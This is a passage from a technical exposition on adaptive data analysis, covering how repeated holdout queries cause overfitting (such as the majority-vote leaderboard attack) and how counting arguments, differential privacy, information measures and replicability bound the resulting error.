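where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With k = 1,000, this is Φ(0.252), or about 60%. The vote has combined a thousand tiny lucky advantages into a large one. On new messages, the final classifier is still right only half the time.

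The formula depends only on the ratio k/n, and it gives 79% when there are as many submissions as labels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that a similar attack on 1,000 labels raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The final classifier's public score greatly overstated its accuracy, which stayed near 50% on the other 8,000 labels. The attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels. The competition platform Kaggle rounded scores to 0.00001.

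When k is small compared with n, the false gain is about 0.32·√(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) improves the attack by weighting the votes by score. If each classifier's weight is proportional to its score's distance from one half, the holdout accuracy rises to Φ(√(k/n)), or 62% in the worked case.

Overfitting is harder when there are more than two classes. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m equally likely classes, k queries to a test set of n examples can raise the measured accuracy by at most order √(k/(mn)), up to logarithmic factors, when k is small compared with n/m. They also attacked the ImageNet test set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. Even using a trained model's predictions, their best attack gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries. With two classes and the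 same ratio of queries to examples, a simple majority vote gains 10 percentage points.

### Counting the classifiers that the scores could have produced

The contestant submitted 1,001 classifiers. Applying the union bound to them with δ = 0.05 gives a margin of 0.023, so no classifier should score above about 52.3%. The final one scored 60%, and the probability of a score that high is below 10⁻⁸⁶ for a classifier fixed in advance.

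The mistake is to treat the final classifier as one entry on a list of 1,001. The first 1,000 classifiers were complete before anyone saw a score, so the margin does hold for them. The last one depends on which of them the contestant reversed. Each score leads to one of two choices, so the k scores could have produced up to 2^k final classifiers. Once the contestant has generated the random classifiers, we could in principle write down all 2^k majority votes before looking at a single label. The union bound applies to that list, and the margin becomes

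√( (k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this is √(696.8/20,000) ≈ 0.187. The corrected bound allows scores up to 68.7%, so it holds, but its margin is eight times as wide.

| Random classifiers (k) | Holdout accuracy of the majority vote | Limit if we count k + 1 classifiers | Limit if we count 2^k classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| 100 | 53.2% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
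| 1,000 | 60.0% | 52.3% | 68.7% |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 52.5% | none |

The incorrect limit fails from about 40 submissions onwards. The correct margin grows like 0.59·√(k/n). This is less than twice the attack's actual gain, so a better proof could not remove the growth with √k.

Only the last of the 1,001 submissions was adaptive, so a single choice made after seeing the scores is enough to replace the log k in the error bound with k.

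### Short feedback limits overfitting

The count of 2^k is an example of a general rule that Dwork and colleagues stated in 2015. Suppose the analyst's feedback from the data can take at most 2^b values, so that b bits are enough to describe it. For each possible value, the hypothesis the analyst would choose next is fixed in advance, so it has some small probability β of looking misleadingly good on the data. By the union bound, the hypothesis the analyst actually chooses is misleading with probability at most 2^b·β, a bound that doubles with each extra bit of feedback.

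In the last formula for the margin, k·ln 2 becomes b·ln 2. The rule holds for any class of hypotheses and any way the analyst chooses among them. It also extends to many steps, because the numbers of bits from each step add up.

Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, a method that answers only yes-or-no questions about the holdout set, such as whether a filter's accuracy is at least 90%. Suppose the analyst asks 1,000 such questions, and the method stops after the tenth "no". There are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible sequences of 1,000 answers with at most ten "no"s, so 78 bits are enough to identify one. For n = 10,000, the margin is then 0.054, compared with 0.187 for 1,000 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. The majority-vote attack would fail here because about half of its answers are "no", which would soon stop the method.

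Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm applies the same idea to competitions. It updates a contestant's score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set amount, say 0.05, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that amount. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the score can change only about 20 times. Blum and Hardt use a counting argument to show that about 360 bits describe the feedback from 1,000 submissions, and about 580 bits the feedback from a million. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the best score on the leaderboard is then within 0.16 of the best true accuracy after 1,000 submissions, and within 0.19 after a million. The drawback is that contestants learn almost nothing about submissions that do not improve on the best.

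Counting bits can greatly overstate the risk of overfitting, because it treats all bits as equally informative about the sample. A score on 10,000 messages can take 10,001 values, so it counts as about 13 bits. The margin for 1,000 full scores is therefore 0.68, which is too wide to be useful, but even the weighted vote gains only 0.12.

### How many adaptive queries a mechanism can answer

A mechanism does not have to return the empirical mean. By adding carefully chosen noise, a fast mechanism can answer on the order of n² adaptive queries at a fixed accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors. Several lower bounds show that no fast mechanism can do much better in general.

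*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved the first of these results, with a limit of about n³ queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduced the limit to order n², so k adaptive queries require at least on the order of √k examples. Both papers prove one version for all mechanisms and another for efficient mechanisms, whose running time is polynomial in n and in the number of bits d that describe an example.

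| Source | Mechanisms that fail | Queries needed | Bits per example (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardt and Ullman | Efficient ones | About n³ | Somewhat more than log n |
| Hardt and Ullman | All | About n³ | About n³ |
| Steinke and Ullman | Efficient ones | Order n² | Somewhat more than log n |
| Steinke and Ullman | All | Order n² | Order n² |

The results for efficient mechanisms rely on a standard assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The other results don't need this assumption but require very high-dimensional data. Hardt and Ullman give genetic studies as a realistic example, with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

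All these attacks recover the mechanism's sample from its answers. The analyst chooses a uniform distribution over a large set of numbered records, each containing its own secret key. In every query, the analyst encrypts each record's value with that record's key. An efficient mechanism can decrypt only the values for the records in its sample, so its answers have to depend on those values.

The values follow a fingerprinting code, which comes from digital watermarking. A film company can give every customer a slightly different copy. If several customers then combine their copies into a pirate version, the company can still identify at least one of them. In the attack, the sampled records correspond to the pirates and the mechanism's answers to the pirate copy. Hardt and Ullman identify one record with roughly n² queries and repeat this about n times. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive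 code, which is like watermarking a television series and cancelling each pirate's subscription as soon as the company identifies them. Once the analyst knows nearly the whole sample, they can easily construct a query whose empirical mean is far from its population mean.

A mechanism with unlimited computing power could break ordinary encryption, so the keys must be as long as all the values they hide. This is why results that cover all mechanisms need so many bits per example. With fewer bits, slow mechanisms can do much better. About √d·log(k)/α³ examples are enough for k adaptive queries, but the known algorithms take time of order 2^d per query. Lyu and Talwar (2024) show in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* that this number of examples is nearly optimal for mechanisms whose answers are accurate for both the sample and the population.

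The exact dependence on α is still open for high-dimensional data. Adding noise requires about √k/α² examples, while the general lower bound is √k/α, which is ten times smaller for α = 0.1. Nissim and colleagues closed the gap in 2018, up to logarithmic factors, for mechanisms that also keep the empirical mean of every query close to its population mean. All general-purpose mechanisms known at the time did this.

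Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, prove that a deterministic mechanism fails after only about n·log n queries if the analyst has unlimited computing power. The analyst lists every sample consistent with the answers so far and simulates the mechanism on each. In the simpler case where the mechanism sees only a query's values on its own sample, the queries can ask whether a record's number is at most j. As j increases, the correct answer rises gradually from 0 to 1, and each step affects only the samples that contain record j. So at some j, about half of the remaining samples would lead to an answer above 1/2 and half to an answer below it, and the analyst can eliminate about half of them by asking that query.

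If the mechanism has b random bits, the analyst needs only about b more queries, so the mechanism needs on the order of n² random bits to answer n² queries. If the analyst has limited computing power, a deterministic mechanism can still answer about n² queries by extracting a few random bits from its sample and stretching them with a pseudorandom generator.

### Analysts who are not adversaries

These lower bounds require an unusual analyst. In the encryption attacks, the analyst knows the whole distribution, including every secret key, but not which records were sampled. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone who knows the distribution has little reason to ask about it. Real analysts also want correct answers and do not try to make the mechanism fail.

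Nissim and colleagues remove the analyst's special knowledge with a balanced model, in which one algorithm chooses the distribution, another asks the queries, and the two cannot communicate. The limit of order n² still holds for efficient mechanisms if public-key cryptography is possible. In their attack, every record contains its own secret key for decrypting and a shared public key that anyone can use to encrypt. The analyst first asks for the public key one bit at a time. Each bit is the same in every record, so an accurate mechanism has to reveal it. The analyst can then run the earlier attack without knowing any secret key. However, Nissim and colleagues also prove that no attack with this structure can defeat a mechanism with unlimited computing power. Such a mechanism may therefore be able to answer far more than n² queries in the balanced model, even for high-dimensional data.

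Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, instead study "progressive" analysts, who gradually forget past answers. When two such analysts with different memories receive the same new answer, the difference between their memories is multiplied by at most c, where c < 1. Memories also have finite precision, so old answers eventually have no effect. After k queries, the error is of order √(K·log k/n), where K = ln(1/(1−c))/ln(1/c). K is 1 for c = 0.5, about 22 for c = 0.9 and about 460 for c = 0.99, so the gain over the worst case is large only for analysts who forget quickly. Gradient descent with a penalty on large parameters is progressive because each step shrinks the old parameters before subtracting the new gradient. The majority-vote attack falls outside this class because it gives the first score as much weight as the last.

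Zrnic and Hardt also consider conservative analysts, who give new answers less and less weight. If the weight falls by a constant factor at each step, the error grows only with the fourth root of log k.

Limiting the number of rounds can help too. A round is a batch of queries that do not depend on one another's answers. Having few rounds does not by itself make empirical means safe, since the majority-vote attack has only two. But if the start of each round is known, a mechanism can use a fresh part of the data for each. If it scores the 1,000 random classifiers on 5,000 messages and the final one on the other 5,000, all 1,001 scores are within 0.033 of the truth with probability at least 95%. The margin grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With 400 rounds, each gets only 25 messages, and the margin is 0.46.

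The number of rounds in an analysis is not always obvious. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaptFun, a tool that computes an upper bound on that number from the analysis program before it runs. The tool builds a graph of which queries can affect later ones, limits how often each loop can repeat, and finds the longest chain of dependent queries. One program in the paper measures how strongly each of 400 attributes correlates with a label, then makes one query that depends on all the results, for a total of 401 queries in two rounds. In the paper's experiments, splitting the data gave the lowest error for this program, while a program with 400 rounds benefited from Gaussian noise. The bound covers only the program itself, so it excludes any rounds added when a person reads the output and writes a new program for the same data.

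*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) restricts the data distribution rather than the analyst. Suppose everyone knows how the messages are distributed but not which ones are spam. An efficient mechanism can then answer k adaptive queries with a number of examples that grows only like log k, whatever the dimension of the data. It answers from a rough model of the data, uses the sample only to check whether each answer is too far off, and corrects the model when one is. It makes at most on the order of 1/α² corrections, so a short description of them determines everything the analyst sees, and the counting argument applies.

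The majority-vote attack fails against this mechanism. Before any corrections, the model assigns equal probability to both labels, so it gives each random classifier an accuracy of about 50%. The scores on the sample differ from this by only about half a percentage point, which is too little to trigger a correction when the accuracy parameter is, say, α = 0.1. The contestant therefore learns nothing about which classifiers to reverse.

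## Stability of the output distribution, and why it survives adaptive choice

Noise makes a mechanism safe for adaptive use by keeping the probability of every possible output nearly the same when one example changes. Uniform stability requires only that the loss stay nearly the same, so a learner can be uniformly stable even if its output includes the whole training set.

### A stable predictor that contains its training data

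The newcomer from the earlier example predicts that a papaya is tasty with probability p, the share of tasty papayas in the sample. With n = 10,000, p has at most four decimal places, and the algorithm is uniformly stable with γ = 0.0002. Suppose the newcomer also encodes the colour, softness and label of every sampled papaya as a string of digits and appends it to p from the seventh decimal place on. This changes the prediction by less than a millionth, so γ rises only to 0.000202 and the expected gap stays tiny.

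But anyone who reads those digits can build the memoriser, whose gap is 1/2. In *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016) point out that a learner can generalise well and still encode its training set in the hypothesis it returns. This can happen unintentionally. In the two-query attack, the exact empirical mean identifies the whole sample, even though replacing one example changes the mean by at most 1/n.

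Rounding p to four places would remove the extra digits, but it would not stop the majority-vote attack.

### Differential privacy

A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ_p)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set O of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ_p.

The datasets are fixed here, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. If δ_p = 0, the privacy is called pure. Under pure privacy with ε = 0.1, replacing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) call the same definition max-KL stability to stress its relation to other kinds of algorithmic stability.

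The newcomer's padded prediction fails this test. If O contains only the number that the newcomer reports for S, the output falls in O with probability 1 on S and probability 0 on a neighbouring dataset with a different papaya. So δ_p must be 1, and the definition then guarantees nothing. The same argument applies to every deterministic algorithm whose output depends on the data.

Suppose the newcomer adds noise to the padded p from a Laplace distribution, whose density at distance x from its centre is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). Replacing one papaya moves the padded p by at most 0.000101, so it changes the output's density at any point by a factor of at most e^(0.000101/b). With b = 0.001, the output is 0.101-differentially private. The noise has an average size of 0.001, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.005 already in p.

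This noise is about a thousand times larger than the part of the number that held the hidden string, so the digits from the seventh place on are almost uniformly random. The first few digits also reveal little about any one papaya. An observer might know the other 9,999 papayas and think the last one is equally likely to be tasty or not. After seeing the noisy answer, this observer can be at most 52.5% sure of its label.

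### Post-processing and composition

In an adaptive analysis, an algorithm computes something from the data, the analyst uses the result to decide what to compute next, and the cycle repeats. Differential privacy has one property that covers the computation and another that covers the analyst's decision.

**Post-processing** covers the thinking. Let f be any computation on the output that does not look at the data again, let T be a set of final results, and let f⁻¹(T) be the set of outputs that f turns into a result in T. Then

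P[f(A(S)) ∈ T] = P[A(S) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] + δ_p = e^ε · P[f(A(S′)) ∈ T] + δ_p.

So f(A(S)) is at least as private as A(S). If f is randomised, the inequality holds for each outcome of its randomness and therefore on average.

**Composition** covers repeated use of the data. Suppose one algorithm is ε₁-differentially private and outputs y₁, and a second algorithm takes both the data and y₁ as input and outputs y₂. The probability of the pair (y₁, y₂) is the probability of y₁ times the probability of y₂ given y₁. If the second algorithm is ε₂-differentially private for every fixed y₁, replacing one example multiplies these two probabilities by at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. The values of δ_p also add.

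This basic rule assumes that every step leaks as much as possible in the same direction. In fact the log-ratio of probabilities is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and its average is much smaller than ε. Over k steps it therefore behaves more like a random walk. The advanced rule, as Dwork and colleagues state it, is that k adaptive steps, each (ε, δ_p)-differentially private, are together (ε′, kδ_p + δ′)-differentially private, with

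ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

for any δ′ > 0. With k = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the basic rule gives a total of 10 and the advanced rule gives 1.76. The basic rule is better up to about 28 steps. The square root of k in this formula is the reason that noisy mechanisms need on the order of √k examples for k adaptive queries instead of k.

Uniform stability has neither property. In a counterexample, the first algorithm reports the padded p, and the second ignores the data and builds a memoriser from whatever string of digits it receives. The second algorithm has γ = 0, because its output never changes for a fixed string. Together they return the memoriser of the sample, so the combined algorithm has γ = 1. Cummings and colleagues attribute the problem to most classical definitions measuring distances between outputs rather than between distributions over outputs. A later computation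 can turn two nearby outputs into very different ones, but it can't make two nearly identical distributions easier to tell apart.

### From privacy to a small average gap

Differential privacy does imply uniform stability, and the bound on the average gap follows from that. Let the loss lie in [0,1] and fix a test point z. The mean of a quantity in [0,1] is the integral over t from 0 to 1 of the probability that it exceeds t. Applying the definition to each of these probabilities gives

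E[ℓ(A(S), z)] ≤ e^ε · E[ℓ(A(S′), z)] + δ_p ≤ E[ℓ(A(S′), z)] + (e^ε − 1) + δ_p.

The last step holds because the loss is at most 1. Exchanging S and S′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so γ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ_p. The swapping argument for uniformly stable algorithms bounds the expected gap by γ. A purely private learner (δ_p = 0) therefore has an expected gap of at most e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1.

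The first inequality is stronger than the second when losses are small. It implies that the expected population risk is at most e^ε times the expected empirical risk, plus δ_p. If a purely private spam filter with ε = 0.1 has an average training error of 1%, its average error on new mail is at most 1.105%.

According to Dwork and colleagues, this result was folklore among experts before 2014. It matters for adaptive analysis because privacy survives post-processing. If an analyst sees the data only through private answers, any query q that the analyst chooses is also the output of a private algorithm. The average difference between its empirical mean q(S) and its population mean is therefore at most e^ε − 1 + δ_p, even if the analyst is trying to overfit.

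### The transfer theorem

An average over samples is not enough for an analyst who has one sample and needs all k answers to be right. A transfer theorem carries accuracy over from the sample to the population. It has four premises:

1. The n examples are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The analyst learns about the sample only from the mechanism's answers.
3. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within α of the empirical mean of its query.
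4. The complete record of queries and answers is (ε, δ_p)-differentially private, whatever strategy the analyst follows.

In the version by Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, it follows for any c, d > 0 that every answer is within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of its population mean, except with probability at most β/c + δ_p/d. For example, let α = 0.05, ε = 0.04 and β = δ_p = 0.00005, and choose c = d = 0.002. All the answers are then within 0.097 of the truth with probability at least 95%.

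Premises 3 and 4 trade off against each other. A mechanism that reports exact empirical means satisfies premise 3 perfectly but fails premise 4, while one that always answers 1/2 satisfies premise 4 perfectly but fails premise 3. Premise 2 fails if the analyst has opened the raw file or if a colleague has published an exact statistic from the same data. Premise 1 fails if every message appears five times in the data, and a mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy then protects each message only at level 5ε.

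#### Comparing moments

Dwork and colleagues proved the first transfer theorem by comparing the sample with fresh data T. Raising an average over n examples to the power m gives an average over all lists of m examples, where each list contributes the product of its m values. Putting fresh examples in those m places changes the dataset in at most m entries, so under pure privacy it changes any probability by a factor of at most e^(mε). For a query q chosen by the algorithm, this gives

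E[q(S)^m | q] ≤ e^(mε) · E[q(T)^m].

The moments on the right are those of an average of independent values, and a bound on a high moment implies that large deviations are rare. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the probability that a private algorithm returns a query with a gap above 0.1 is less than 0.001.

The proof is loose when δ_p is positive because it conditions on an event that involves the chosen query, and dividing by the probability of that event inflates δ_p. The theorem therefore requires an extremely small δ_p, and it uses a union bound to cover k queries.

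#### Selecting the worst of many runs

Bassily and colleagues avoid both problems with an imaginary algorithm called a monitor. Suppose a mechanism gives at least one bad answer with probability above β.

1. Draw about 1/β independent samples, and let the mechanism and the analyst interact separately on each.
2. The monitor, which knows the true distribution, finds the least accurate answer in all of these runs. It returns the query and the number of the run.
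3. Replacing one example affects only one run, and the monitor merely processes the records. By post-processing, it is as private as a single run.
4. With constant probability at least one run contains a bad answer, so the monitor finds one. If the mechanism is accurate on its samples, the query it returns must have very different means on that sample and on the population.
5. A private algorithm can't do this on average. The argument for the average gap extends to an algorithm that sees T samples and names one of them, with the bound e^ε − 1 + Tδ_p.

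Only δ_p is multiplied by the number of samples. The monitor selects just one run, so the probabilities of its T possible choices add up to 1, and the factor e^ε applies to their sum. The monitor also searches all k queries at once, which makes a union bound unnecessary. The new proof reduced the number of examples needed to answer k adaptive queries with accuracy α from order √k/α^2.5 to √k/α², up to logarithmic factors. Feldman and Vondrák adapted the monitor technique for their first bound on uniformly stable algorithms.

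#### Resampling the data

Jung and colleagues use a simpler thought experiment, in which they discard the sample S after the interaction ends and draw a new dataset S′ from the posterior distribution, the distribution of S given everything in the record. S′ and the record have the same joint distribution as S and the record, so if the answers were accurate on S, they must also be accurate on S′.

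The mechanism's answers are fixed before S′ is drawn, so they can reliably match S′ only if they are close to the average over the whole posterior. This step does not use privacy. By Markov's inequality, it adds c to the error and β/c to the failure probability.

Privacy then keeps the posterior close to the population. If the record is purely private (δ_p = 0), Bayes' rule implies that seeing it makes any value of an example at most e^ε times as likely as before. The posterior mean of a query therefore differs from its population mean by at most e^ε − 1. A nonzero δ_p adds 2d to the error and δ_p/d to the failure probability. Adding the two distances proves the theorem.

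This picture also explains how exact answers fail. Once the digits of an answer reveal the sample, the posterior contains only that sample. The mechanism's answers then match the posterior mean exactly, but the posterior is far from the population.

#### What each proof requires

The table gives sufficient conditions for all 1,000 adaptive answers to be within 0.1 of the truth with probability 95%. The privacy values apply to the whole interaction.

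| Proof | Accuracy on the sample (α) | ε | δ_p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dwork and colleagues, moments | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 10⁻⁴¹⁶ |
| Bassily and colleagues, monitor | 0.0125 | 0.0016 | 0.00016 |
| Jung and colleagues, resampling | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00005 |

The monitor argument works with a reasonable δ_p, but its constants are large. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives numerically optimised versions of the older bounds, but Jung and colleagues report that even these beat plain data splitting only on very large datasets.

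With suitably calibrated Gaussian noise, the resampling bound guarantees the answers to the 1,000 queries with about 270,000 examples, while splitting the data into 1,000 separate parts takes about 530,000. The two methods need the same number of examples, roughly 140,000, at about 300 queries. With only 10,000 examples, splitting can guarantee 28 answers and the resampling bound only two, so this theory does not help an analyst with a small dataset.

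The theorem extends beyond statistical queries to any statistic that changes by at most about 1/n when one example changes. The training error of the best decision tree of a given size is one such statistic, although it is not the average of a single fixed function.

### Robust generalisation does not compose

The transfer theorem relies on robust generalisation, a property that follows from differential privacy but can also be required directly. An algorithm generalises robustly if nobody who sees only its output can find a query whose empirical mean is far from its population mean. Nissim and colleagues call this post hoc generalisation. It survives post-processing by definition, and it is weaker than differential privacy. Cummings and colleagues show that every learnable class of binary classifiers has a robustly generalising learner that needs only slightly more data than usual, whereas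 some of these classes have no private learner.

However, robust generalisation does not always survive composition. Nissim and colleagues construct on the order of log n algorithms that each generalise almost as well as possible, but whose combined output lets an analyst overfit almost completely. If analysts have limited computing power, two algorithms are enough. For example, suppose one algorithm uses 100 of its 10,000 messages as a key to encrypt the other 9,900 and publishes only the encrypted text, while a second algorithm publishes the 100 messages. The encrypted text is useless by itself, and the 100 messages alone allow a gap of only about 0.01, but together they reveal the whole sample.

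Some robustly generalising algorithms do compose. Cummings and colleagues prove that compression schemes, which are learners whose output depends on only a few of their training examples, generalise robustly and still do so after adaptive composition. A support vector machine is a compression scheme when few examples determine its boundary.

### Other distances between output distributions

Differential privacy limits the largest ratio between two output distributions. Other definitions use a different distance, and they usually guarantee less.

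Total-variation stability with parameter τ means that the probability of any set of outputs changes by at most τ when one example changes. This is differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ_p = τ, so the average gap is at most τ. Bounding the average does little to limit rare failures. For example, an algorithm that publishes its whole dataset with probability 0.01 and otherwise publishes nothing has τ = 0.01. Its average gap is at most 0.01, but one run in a hundred allows unlimited overfitting. The monitor argument can't rule out these failures, because it would multiply all of τ by the number of runs.

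KL stability uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, under the first distribution, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. Bassily and colleagues require this divergence to be at most 2τ², which implies total-variation stability with parameter τ. KL stability composes better because divergences add up over k steps, so τ grows only by a factor of √k. With τ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the total is 0.032 under KL stability and 1 under total-variation stability alone. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) replaces the worst case over examples with an average over which example is left out. This version also holds after post-processing and leads to a bound on mutual information.

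### Information about the sample

Mutual information measures how much an output Y reveals about the whole sample S, not about one example. It is the average over samples of the KL divergence between the distribution of Y for that sample and the overall distribution of Y. For a loss in [0,1] and independent examples, with I(S; Y) in natural-logarithm units,

|E[gap]| ≤ √( I(S; Y) / (2n) ).

Russo and Zou began this approach in 2016, and Xu and Raginsky extended it in 2017. The proof compares the actual pair (S, Y) with an independent pair that has the same marginal distributions. For the independent pair, the gap is an average of n bounded terms with mean zero, so the mean of e^(t·gap) is at most e^(t²/(8n)). A standard inequality for KL divergence then gives t·E[gap] ≤ I(S; Y) + t²/(8n) for every t > 0, and choosing the best t gives the formula.

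When the newcomer picks the best of 1,000 coin-flip rules using 100 papayas, the choice carries at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about the sample. The bound on the average gap is therefore 0.19, compared with an actual gap of about 0.16. If an algorithm satisfies pure ε-differential privacy and the examples are independent, I(S; Y) is at most nε²/2, so the formula bounds the average gap by ε/2, about half the value from the earlier proof.

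Like total-variation stability, mutual information gives weak control over rare events. Suppose a bad event would have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the output were independent of the sample. Dwork and colleagues point out that one bit of mutual information can raise this probability to as much as 1/200.

#### Conditional mutual information

Mutual information can also be infinite for a good learner. Suppose the features are real numbers and the newcomer draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the tasty papayas in the sample. The sides of the rectangle reveal four feature values exactly, which is an infinite amount of information.

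Conditional mutual information (CMI), which Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced in 2020, avoids this problem. Its definition uses 2n examples drawn in n pairs, with a coin flip for each pair deciding which member enters the training set. CMI measures how much someone who already knows all 2n examples could learn about the coin flips from the output. It is never more than n·ln 2, and the average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n).

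For a fixed set of 2n papayas, at most four determine the rectangle, so it can take at most about (2n)⁴ forms. For n = 10,000, CMI is therefore at most 4·ln(20,000) ≈ 39.6, and the average gap is at most 0.089. The memoriser reveals every coin flip, so its bound is larger than 1.

#### Max-information

Max-information replaces the average in mutual information with a worst case. An output has at most b bits of max-information if seeing it never makes any dataset more than 2^b times as likely as it was before. The approximate version allows exceptions of total probability β. Under this version, if an event has probability at most x for every output fixed in advance, it has probability at most 2^b·x + β for the output computed from the dataset.

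Dwork and colleagues introduced this measure to unite two kinds of argument. An output that can take only 2^b values has approximate max-information of at most b + log₂(1/β) bits, which essentially recovers the counting argument for short feedback. Purely private algorithms also have low max-information. With ε = 0.01, n = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 4.6 bits if the examples are independent, so the failure probability of any standard test can rise by a factor of about 24. Without independence, the bound is 144 bits. Max-information bounds that hold for every distribution of datasets add up under adaptive composition, so one analysis can cover both private steps and steps with short outputs.

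*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) presents a measure that gives a similar guarantee and also composes. Computing it requires knowing which datasets are possible but not how likely each one is.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) applies the counting argument to language models. Its method improves a trained model using only the outcomes of comparisons between candidate changes. A choice between two candidates reveals one bit, so the number of steps that are safe from overfitting is proportional to the dataset's size divided by the bits revealed per step.

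### Replicability and global stability

Replicability is defined using two independent samples rather than two neighbouring ones. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs with the same random seed, one on each sample, return exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. Impagliazzo and colleagues introduced the definition in 2022.

The newcomer can make the share of tasty papayas replicable by rounding it to a grid with spacing 0.1, whose position comes from the random seed. With n = 10,000, the shares from two samples typically differ by about 0.006. They round to different values only if a rounding boundary falls between them, which happens about 6% of the time. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.05.

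A replicable output generalises because, with probability 1 − ρ, it equals the output from an independent sample, which was computed without S. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap on S therefore exceeds t with probability at most ρ + 2·exp(−2nt²). Over k adaptive steps, the values of ρ add up. To keep their sum fixed, this simple rounding method needs a number of examples that grows like k², far more than noisy answers need.

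Global stability is a weaker condition, which requires only that, for each distribution, the algorithm return one particular hypothesis with probability at least p. That hypothesis is very unlikely to have a large gap, but the definition doesn't restrict what the algorithm returns the rest of the time. Global stability also composes badly, because if p = 1/2, the samples on which one step returns its usual output may be exactly those on which the next step does not. Bun, Livni and Moran used global stability in 2020 as a step towards private learning, by running a globally stable algorithm on many separate samples and then using a private selection rule to pick a hypothesis that comes up often.

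| Notion | Guarantee for one output | After k adaptive steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total-variation stability τ | Average gap at most τ | kτ |
| KL stability τ | Average gap at most τ | τ√k |
| Mutual information I | Average gap at most √(I/(2n)) | Adds up, if each later bound allows for what earlier outputs revealed |
| Conditional mutual information | Average gap at most √(2·CMI/n) | Adds up, under the same condition |
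| Max-information, b bits | Bad events at most 2^b times as likely, plus β | Bits and β add up, for bounds that hold for every distribution of datasets |
| ρ-replicability | Gap above t with probability at most ρ + 2·exp(−2nt²) | kρ |
| Global stability p | Small gap for one frequent output only | Can fail after two steps |

The condition on mutual information matters because earlier outputs change what is known about the sample. Given those outputs, the examples may no longer be independent, so a bound that assumes independence may not apply to the next step.

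### Releasing only predictions

Some trained models never need to be published. A mail provider, for example, can keep its spam filter on its own servers and return only a label for each incoming message. For this setting, Dwork and Feldman defined private prediction in 2018, which requires differential privacy for the label of any single message instead of for the whole filter.

One way to make the label differentially private is to split the 10,000 training messages into 100 groups of 100 and train a separate filter on each. For a new message, let v be the number of filters that vote "spam". The provider answers "spam" at random, with odds of e^(ε(v − 50)) to 1. Replacing one training message affects only one filter, so it changes v by at most 1 and the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. The label is therefore ε-differentially private. With ε = 0.1, the provider answers "spam" with probability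 98% when the vote is 90 to 10, and 73% when it is 60 to 40.

Private prediction is enough to keep the expected gap between training error and true error at most e^ε − 1, because the proof of that bound uses privacy only for the loss at one test point at a time. Private prediction is also easier to achieve than full privacy, and it allows accurate learning for some classes that have no accurate private learner.

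However, every further prediction uses the data again. By the advanced composition rule with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, 1,000 predictions with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of about 27, which is far too large for a useful guarantee. If the provider instead publishes a differentially private filter once, users can label as many messages as they like without increasing ε, because every label is post-processing.

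## Adding noise to answers and to the choice of a hypothesis

Random noise can make both answers and choices distributionally stable. A mechanism that publishes scores adds noise to each one. A mechanism that picks the best of several spam filters can add noise to their scores and publish only the name of the filter with the highest noisy score. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one example, but more noise makes the answers less accurate.

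### Gaussian noise on every answer

The Gaussian mechanism answers each query with its empirical mean plus fresh noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Replacing one example moves the empirical mean by at most 1/n. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same σ is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so here it is at most 1/(2n²σ²). Bassily and colleagues define KL-stability with parameter τ as requiring this divergence to be at most 2τ², so one answer is KL-stable with τ = 1/(2nσ).

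Over k adaptive answers τ grows by a factor of √k. It then bounds the average gap between the empirical and population means of any query that the analyst constructs from the answers:

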